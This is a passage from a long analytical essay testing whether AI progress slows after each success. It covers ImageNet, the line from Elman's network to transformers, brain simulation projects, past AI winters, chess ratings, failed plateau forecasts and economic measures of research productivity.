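The error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. The proportional drop was smaller in 2013 and in the last two competitions, when the error rate reached 2.3% and there was little room left for improvement. For comparison, one person who had practised on the categories got about 5% wrong.

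The Toronto team used an older design. In 1980, the year of Marr and Hildreth's theory of edges, the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a layered network modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's cells, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one with backpropagation. The Toronto team had far more photographs and ran the training on graphics chips. So Hubel and Wiesel's discovery did lead to artificial vision, but after a delay that had a lot to do with slow computers and small collections of images, which is a different cause from the one Plebe and Perconti proposed.

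The new networks also helped researchers study brain areas beyond V1. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded from almost 300 sites in two of these areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, while macaques looked at pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They compared the recordings with thousands of candidate networks. The better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex. The last layers of their best network predicted about half of the explainable variation in that area, and a middle layer did about as well for V4. They had trained the network only to recognise objects, and used the recordings only in a final step that matched its units to each site. Predicting a brain area's responses is not the same as explaining them, but it was an advance on 2011, when Plebe and Perconti wrote that nobody had rigorously simulated anything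 beyond V1.

AI models are still surprisingly bad at some visual tasks beyond naming the main object in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses.

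On Kelly and colleagues' first pool of questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. Extra reasoning doesn't help much with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and 3 in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also reports that models are consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.

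The 73% somewhat overstates the problem, because more than half of the questions include an image and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Even on these questions, the 18 models averaged 83% on the vision questions in a single try. Vision research therefore fits half of the slowdown hypothesis, since success at naming objects left a larger problem unsolved but progress did not slow afterwards.

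### From Elman's network to large language models

Plebe and Perconti's claim about language was out of date when they made it. In 1990 Elman trained a network with a vocabulary of 29 words on 10,000 sentences of two or three words each. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network with a vocabulary of more than 16,000 words to predict the next word in real text, and it did better than the standard statistical method. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used an Elman network for speech recognition. On newspaper text it reduced the number of misrecognised words by about 18% compared with a standard model trained on the same data.

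Plebe and Perconti may have meant that nobody had shown as strikingly that a network can pick up grammar from examples. That claim is easier to defend, but it concerns the importance of the results rather than what language models could do. *Making sense of transformer success* (2025), which the two wrote with colleagues at Messina, credits Bengio's group with the first neural word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers that the network learns during training. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so what the network learns about "cat" partly carries over to "dog".

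Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from Elman's task on a vastly larger scale. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T-1})

Here w₁ is the first word, and the vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = -Σ log P(w_t | all earlier words)

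which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Any regularity in the text can reduce the loss. Grammar helps to predict that a verb is coming, but completing "the capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact, and completing the last line of a calculation requires arithmetic.

Elman's network carries its memory forward one word at a time, so information about a distant word has to pass through every step in between and tends to fade. More data could not easily fix this. Plebe writes that such recurrent networks succeeded only with fairly short and simple sentences. This is too harsh, since Google Translate switched to an improved recurrent network in 2016. The design was also slow to train, because each step had to wait for the one before.

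In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the Transformer, which drops recurrence in favour of a mechanism called attention. The model turns each word's embedding into three further lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, it compares that word's query with the key of every word j it may look at, and then adds up the values in proportion to how well they match:

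output_i = Σ a_ij v_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

The weights a_ij sum to 1, and d is the length of the lists. A word 500 places back is now one step away. During training, the model can process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to improve machine translation and had no plan to build a general model of language.

Elman's sentences contained about 27,000 words. According to *Making sense of transformer success*, Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half a billion times as many. Developers now add training based on people's ratings of the models' answers and on rewards for solving problems, but next-word prediction still supplies most of what this later training builds on.

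By late 2026 these models could do more than hold a conversation. As examples of recent progress, Kelly and colleagues list a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

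*The New Associationism* (2026) concludes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has fulfilled the promise of connectionism, the research tradition to which Elman belonged. It credits particular kinds of many-layered network, not neural networks in general. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) similarly describes major progress in overcoming the limits of older connectionist models. Plebe and Perconti were right that Elman's toy model was far from human language. They took the slow twenty years after it as typical of what follows a success, but the same idea needed better architecture and much more computing power.

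### Nerve cells and simulated brains

The work that followed Hodgkin and Huxley's equations looks more like a slowdown. In 2005 Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, and in 2009 he said a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his group published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. It reproduced several activity patterns known from experiments, but it could not see, learn or control a body. A later version had 4.2 million neurons, and the project ended in 2024.

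Markram also helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management, and the project then moved away from simulating a whole brain. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform for neuroscientists and many smaller studies, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

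Single neurons are also more complicated than the units in artificial networks. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of the cell and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage already present at that point of the cell. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

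This is probably the best example of Plebe and Perconti's pattern. The cell model uses equations of the kind Hodgkin and Huxley introduced, and decades after their success, researchers were still finding out how much computation one cell performs. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulation of a neuron, so a real one may be more complicated still. But the number of layers they needed also depends on the type of network they used. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial unit with several internal memories that decay at different speeds. It matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights, whereas the earlier network needed millions.

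Recent brain maps and simulations are much larger than earlier ones. Researchers published the complete wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and that of an adult fruit fly's roughly 139,000 neurons in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about half a billion synapses, along with recordings of how some 75,000 of its neurons responded to videos. Later that year the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse's entire cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The run showed that computers can handle a model of that size, but it didn't establish that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex, since nobody has measured most of those synapses individually.

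Neuroscientists therefore gather data and run simulations much faster than they did in 2011, but explanations have come more slowly. Plebe wrote in 2023 that for most cognitive functions, nobody can say how neurons carry them out. He named two rare exceptions, the way the hippocampus represents places and low-level vision. For the second he cited Hubel and Wiesel, whose discovery was by then more than sixty years old.

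### Why slow neuroscience did not slow AI

The obvious explanation is that AI researchers stopped needing to understand the brain. Plebe says that the Transformer's inventors all came from computing, knew no neuroscience and took no inspiration from the brain. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* that neural networks are "inspired by biological brains", which is true of their origins. The idea of a network of simple neuron-like units came from biology, and so did the layout of Fukushima's network. But engineers had both ideas by 1980, and most of the later gains came from better training methods, larger datasets, faster chips and new architectures, none of which required a new discovery about the brain.

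AI has advanced most in language, even though *Making sense of transformer success* describes the way a brain understands and produces language as "essentially a mystery". Low-level vision is among the best-understood functions of the brain, but simple visual errors are still one of AI's most persistent weaknesses. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if AI progress depended on neuroscience. Language models had an enormous supply of text and an easy way to score predictions, which seems to have mattered more than any theory of how people talk.

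Neuroscientists now also take ideas from AI. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, with many researchers hoping that deep networks will supply theories of perception, thought and action. Plebe recounts one line of this work, in which Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues compared brain scans of people listening to stories with the internal activity of GPT-2, an early language model, as it processed the same words. The model's activity corresponded to brain activity in areas that deal with meaning, but hardly at all in areas that process sound.

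Plebe thinks such findings may even deepen the mystery, because researchers then have to explain why two such different systems resemble each other. They don't understand the language models very well either. One of the few mechanisms they have worked out is the "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. Researchers found it in a Transformer with two layers, years after much larger models were already writing essays.

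The slowdown hypothesis holds up better as a claim about understanding than about building. In 2012 Plebe and Perconti assumed that the two would advance together, but engineers have since built capable systems that they cannot fully explain. This removes one reason to expect AI to slow down, but not others, such as a shortage of data or electricity.

### What Plebe and Perconti wrote later

Plebe and Perconti at least partly changed their minds about the prospects for AI. In 2020 they revisited their earlier scepticism in light of deep learning and proposed a "pluralistic" view of the singularity, in which intelligence consists of many separate abilities and spreads through smart devices and the internet. They thought this might be more likely to lead to intelligence that nobody owns or uses than to a superintelligent machine. This view is far from their 2012 forecast, but it also differs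 from Good's intelligence explosion.

In an article for cognitive scientists the same year, they argued that deep learning had become useful for studying the mind, though its developers had mostly pursued engineering goals. They compared this to exaptation in biology, when a feature that evolved for one function comes to serve another, as feathers probably did. They also asked why networks with no body, no activity of their own and no awareness of context were the closest match to the brain's visual activity. That question is awkward for their 2011 argument, which cited embodied cognition as a reason to doubt that an isolated machine could become ultraintelligent.

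Plebe and Perconti (2022), in *The Future of the Artificial Mind*, describe a renaissance in AI after "decades of stagnation", with machines that surpass people at visual recognition. The fifth chapter is titled "An Unexpected Renaissance Age", and the last considers a future in which intelligence is everywhere but it is hard to say whose it is. In 2023 Plebe again called the rise of AI sudden and completely unexpected. He added that critics of language models often keep citing errors that newer models no longer make.

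"Stagnation" fairly describes much of the period from which Plebe and Perconti drew their original evidence. Two of their three fields really did go through a slow stretch, but they mistakenly treated it as a permanent feature of research on intelligence. Their later forecasts are mostly about how intelligence will be distributed and who will be responsible for it, and much less about how fast it will improve.

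### A missing ability after each success

A weaker version of the hypothesis, that each success exposes an ability machines lack, could still be true. When networks learned to name objects, it became clear how badly they count them. Language models' occasional failures on easy questions became more noticeable once the models could answer hard ones.

Kelly and colleagues designed their test around those failures. They arranged the 544 questions in groups of four close variants and counted a group as solved only if a model got all four variants right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but by the stricter standard they solved only 86% of the groups on average. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they can solve at least one variant in practically every group.

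The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of answers right. If its errors fell at random, it would solve about 70% of the groups, since 0.978 to the power of 16 is about 0.70. It solved 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. It would fail about 2% of the questions, or roughly 11, on all four attempts. These failures look more like specific things the model cannot do than careless slips, although a few of the questions may be faulty. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from inconsistent answers.

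People will probably keep finding such gaps, partly because they look for them. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, and expect the standard for a "basic" ability to rise as models improve. As in Plebe and Perconti's own mathematical model, a longer list of known problems does not show that progress is slowing.

The weaker version predicts a slowdown only if each newly exposed gap takes longer to close than the ones before it. The visual gap seems to be closing quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31% of the groups of vision questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, solved 62%. OpenAI went from 74% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that older models had failed, which could make any newer model look better than it is. None of these four was among those older models, so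 the comparison should be mostly fair, although the tested models' answers also influenced the final choice of questions.

Kelly and colleagues cite research by Stephan Rabanser and others on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The research found that agents' consistency from run to run had improved more slowly than their overall accuracy. If a gap of this kind does hold AI back, unreliability is a more likely cause than vision, because a single bad step can ruin a long task.

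## Past slumps in AI and past predictions of a plateau

An AI winter is a period in which governments and companies lose interest in AI research and cut its funding. Historians usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. AI programs can keep improving on less money, so a winter is evidence of a slowdown only if their abilities stalled too.

### The slump of the 1970s

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists advising the US government, reported that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost. American funding for the field soon mostly disappeared. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the impact its founders promised. After his report came out in 1973,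 the British government stopped supporting AI at most universities.

One of Lighthill's main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences when looking two moves ahead for each side, and more than two trillion when looking four ahead. Methods that solved small puzzles therefore failed on large ones. This resembles the pattern Plebe and Perconti describe, because the early successes led researchers to a much harder problem.

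The US Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The department's research agency, DARPA, paid for most American AI research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's funding for the three leading universities hardly fell, but its officials wanted more reports and more tangible results.

In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. The statistical method behind an earlier Carnegie Mellon system later led to a commercial dictation program, which went on sale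 in 1997.

The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*. He found that the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than computer science as a whole. Haigh suggests that cuts hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and that the field remembered a general collapse because researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. His figures show that interest in AI grew, but they don't measure what the programs could do.

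### The slump of the late 1980s

The second boom came from expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules to a narrow subject. MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in 1972, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Another system worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Companies invested heavily, and several firms sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI's main programming language. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logic.

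The expert systems turned out to be "brittle", as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it. A small change in knowledge or practice could make a program useless, and it had no common sense. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, because ordinary workstations could now run the same software for less. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. The Fifth Generation project built parallel computers but did not come close to human-like reasoning. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh calls this slump the "real AI Winter".

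This episode fits the slowdown hypothesis better than the 1970s do. Success with specialist knowledge revealed how much ordinary knowledge specialists take for granted, and nobody found a good way to write all of it down as rules. Expert systems did not disappear, however, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 were in use.

Meanwhile, researchers made progress with other methods. LeCun's image-recognition network of 1989 and Elman's language network of 1990 both date from the second winter. In a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh describes a shift towards probabilistic methods and a revival of neural networks, which people usually called machine learning rather than AI. A history that covers only work called "AI" therefore makes the slump look deeper than it was.

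### Chess ratings through both slumps

Chess is one of the few tasks with comparable scores across both periods. Players have Elo ratings, and a lead of x points gives the stronger player an expected share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(-x/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 500 points raises it to about 95%. Masters start at roughly 2200 and grandmasters at 2500. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* collects many of the early ratings.

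| Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Programs at the first computer tournament | about 1400 |
| Around 1980 | Chess 4.9 | 2050 |
| Early 1980s | Belle and Cray Blitz | above 2200 |
| 1988 | HiTech | above 2400 |
| Around 1989 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 2020 | The best programs | above 3500 |

Neither AI winter shows up in the ratings of chess programs. The best programs gained roughly 650 points during the 1970s and reached grandmaster level early in the second winter. The early ratings rest on few games, so small differences between them mean little. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the top program on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* extends the same list to 2018 and reports only one notable jump, in 2008, which was worth about four years of normal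 progress and was partly due to new hardware.

*AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper over those years, but researchers mostly used the savings to buy more machines. Chess was the main exception. Companies lent their fastest computers for it because of its prestige, and researchers designed special chips for it.

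Chess programs needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper, so their steady rise in ratings depended on exponential growth in computing that most other AI researchers did not get. Vision and language could therefore have stagnated while chess improved, for a reason that had little to do with the complexity of intelligence.

Regan also found that the gains in chess flattened over time, and in 2017 the highest rating on the competition site he checked was 3230. Ratings on some lists have since passed 3500, helped by neural networks that evaluate positions, though different lists are not exactly comparable. Ratings may still have a ceiling, because chess games can end in a draw. If a program could draw 10% of its games against a perfect opponent, no opponent could be rated more than about 510 points above it.

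### Six fields of algorithms

Grace's study collected records of progress in six areas: logic problems, games (including chess), factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning.

| Task | Measure | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values that make a logical formula true | Performance in solver competitions | 5% to 15% a year |
| Chess | Elo rating | about 50 points a year |
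| Go | Handicap stones | about 1 a year |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | about 5.5 a year |
| Optimisation with whole numbers | Speed on modern hardware | doubled each year |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | steeply diminishing |

Over a few years, progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly steady. Across the areas studied, better algorithms contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. Grace warns that progress in her sample was probably faster than average. She had noticed the optimisation and physics examples because they had improved quickly, and well-defined tasks tend to improve faster than those that are hard to measure.

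She also points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another. Going from 90% to 91% accuracy in translation may be worth more to users than going from 30% to 31%. In some cases, though, machine learning had slowed on almost any reasonable measure. The accuracy of programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure rose from at most 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93.2% by 2008. Errors more than halved in the first three years and then fell by only about a third in the next sixteen, although the tests differed somewhat.

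Someone extrapolating that record in 2013 would have expected little from machine learning over the next decade. The diminishing returns Grace found were real, but they applied mostly to older methods. She noticed faster progress in some vision tasks and included an email from LeCun about the Toronto team's "smashing victory" at ImageNet. AI Impacts notes in its summary of her study that by 2017 machine learning was widely seen as moving faster.

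### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, a quantity that stood at 600 and was rising by two units a year would take 100 years to reach 800. If an invention took it there in five years, the jump would be 95 years.

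They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained a large, robust jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one, so 32% is a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

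The Toronto team's ImageNet result was a jump equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though this comparison is weak because there were only two earlier years of competition data. The result still changed the direction of AI research, so a modest gain on a benchmark can have large consequences.

Some of the jumps also marked a lasting change of pace. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a new compound in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year until the data end in 1993. For AI, such a change of pace may matter more than a jump, though the survey included no search for a pace that keeps increasing.

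### Predictions of a plateau from 2022 to 2025

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities and, like Moore's law, might stop holding. The laws predict a model's error at guessing words, which he thought was a poor measure of whether it understands them. In his view, making networks larger would not make them truthful or reliable, and researchers should combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

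A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got 86% right on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its predecessor had got 70%, so errors fell by more than half. Marcus was wrong if the wall meant that larger networks would stop improving, but he was right that they would keep stating falsehoods with confidence. His advice to combine methods has also held up in mathematics, where language models now write proofs that a rule-based program checks line by line. But the networks in these systems are larger than those of 2022, and they handle most of the search for a proof.

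The next predictions of a plateau drew on reports from inside the companies. In November 2024 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a member of the Toronto ImageNet team and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In a talk that December, he said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to learn from.

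These reports were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it, even though its gains were in line with scaling laws. But AI as a whole was not levelling off, because gains had already begun to come from elsewhere. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%.

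In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated that a model could improve without further pre-training. Its researchers took a pre-trained model and rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on the same competition rose from 16% to 71%. Sutskever had not predicted a general plateau either. He expected new methods to take over, and he listed using more computing power while a model answers as one candidate.

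Expectations were high when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between a faster and a slower model made the answers worse, and users complained about losing older models they liked. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue and overhyped. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better than this.

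GPT-5 was only a modest step beyond the best models of that spring. METR put its time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, against an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. That is in line with a doubling every seven months. GPT-4's horizon had been about five minutes. People who remembered the leap to GPT-4 were comparing progress over a long interval with progress over a short one. At a constant pace, more frequent releases make each step smaller. If time horizons double every seven months, those of models released four months apart differ by a factor of 1.5, and those of models released 28 months apart by a factor of 16.

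GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still improved models, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 and attributed part of its large gain to better pre-training. The same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at almost five hours. The Riemann hypothesis was proved a year later.

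The undated essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* makes a more sweeping prediction. It puts the chance of AI that keeps improving itself at far below 0.01%, partly because the best systems of the time struggled with "menial cosmetic software changes". AI has since translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The essay also argues that every research field eventually reaches diminishing returns, an argument that does not depend on what AI could do at the time.

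### Optimistic forecasts that failed

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The computer scientist L. Stephen Coles recalls in his 1994 article *Computer Chess* that he later asked Simon about the chess forecast. Simon stood by it with a defence that could excuse almost any failed forecast, saying that he had meant ten years of serious effort and that fewer people had worked on the problem than he expected.

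In 1968 John McCarthy told the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years, and Levy bet £500 that it would not. Levy won the bet in 1978. He lost all four games of a match against the program Deep Thought in 1989, about eleven years after McCarthy's deadline.

Experts with much the same evidence could also reach opposite conclusions. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues wrote that searching deeper, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world-class program "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues predicted that deeper search would produce a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. He and Hsu then helped build Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Regan estimates from the quality of its moves that it played at a level of 2850.

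Coles made a better forecast by extrapolating chess ratings. Computers' ratings were rising by 40 points a year and the best human ratings by two, so he projected that they would meet in 1997. He also thought that parallel computers might bring the date forward to 1994, which was less accurate than the trend alone.

More recent optimists made similar mistakes. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car. By then Google's sister company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week without drivers, but only in a few American cities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better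 at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Marcus opened his 2022 article with Hinton's forecast.

In most of these cases the technology kept improving after the deadline. The forecasters had seen a system handle typical cases and underestimated the time needed to handle rare ones or to do the rest of the job. Such errors are a reason to add years to a forecast of widespread use, but they are weaker evidence that progress in AI stops.

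### How much the record can tell us about the next decade

Three predictions of a plateau made in four years are a small sample. Even if each had a 30% chance of coming true, all three would fail about a third of the time. They were not independent, since they concerned the same family of models and Marcus took part in all three debates. Predictions made well before a real plateau would also look wrong at first, so we would see a run of false alarms whether the plateau was two years away or would never come.

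People also remember forecasts selectively. Simon's became famous because they were bold and came from a founder of the field, while few people remember Coles's line. Vague predictions are also hard to score. For example, if "hitting a wall" means that models still make mistakes, the prediction was true in 2022 and is still true now.

There have been only two AI winters, and the field depended on a handful of public funders during both. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and notes that when commercial interest collapses, research funding suffers too. Losing funding could do more damage now than it did then. In the 1970s most AI programs ran on about as much computing power as in 1960, so funding cuts could not reduce it much. Recent gains have come partly from spending far more on computing power each year, so progress might slow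 if investors stopped paying for that growth.

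## Whether new ideas cost more and more research

Money pays for researchers as well as computing power, and it would buy less progress each year if the remaining ideas were harder to find. Plebe and Perconti came close to this argument but never measured how much research each advance took. Economists have measured this and found falling research productivity in most of the fields they have examined, including some that advanced exponentially for decades.

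### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an argument very close to the slowdown hypothesis. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045 and had written that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as faster computers, and that to produce it people must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their reason: understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".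 They called this the complexity brake.

Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. That is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, and a scientist who understands one pattern understands its copies too. But even a design with a short description can take people a long time to find. The attention formula in the Transformer fits on one line, yet researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before anyone wrote it down.

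Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms doubled in speed roughly every year. The pace since then looks much slower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a figure for linear programming, the same kind of problem, in which algorithms became only nine times faster between 1998 and 2018, doubling in speed about every six years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a single problem can improve much faster than the average, but they don't suggest acceleration.

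The complexity brake probably applies to neuroscience, but AI engineers took the third route. Their research could still have its own brake, and to find out we need to know how much effort each improvement takes.

### Research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a rise in salaries doesn't count as a rise in effort.

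Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling chip density about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth from falling. They also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields, in medicine and at most of the individual firms they studied.

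They chose cases mainly by whether they could match a measure of progress to a measure of effort. The falling price of light, for example, would have been a good case, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they did not know how to add up that effort.

The figures for the whole economy also have a statistical problem. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed them and found that productivity and the number of researchers had risen almost in step (correlation 0.974), which makes it hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. For that purpose, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the measured number of researchers had no effect on growth (p = 0.13). Few people believe it had no effect, but the result means that the case for new ideas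 needing more and more research rests partly on what economists already assumed about research.

### Growth with constant and with rising effort

Economists usually describe the relation between effort and progress with an equation from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

growth rate of A = c R^a A^(-b)

A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves. Ideas get harder to find if b is positive, but if b is zero, a constant number of researchers could keep up exponential growth forever.

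When effort is constant and b is positive, the equation has a simple solution:

A^b = A₀^b + b c R^a t

Here A₀ is the starting level and t is time. The right-hand side rises linearly with time, so in the long run A grows in proportion to t^(1/b). If b is 0.5, A grows with the square of time and the yearly gains increase. If b is 1, the yearly gains are constant, and if b is 2, they shrink. In all three cases, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but A grows without limit.

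For the percentage growth rate to stay constant, R^a has to rise as fast as A^b. That happens when

growth rate of A = (a/b) × growth rate of R

The ratio a/b is the returns parameter, r. When effort grows exponentially, r is also the number of times the technology's level doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

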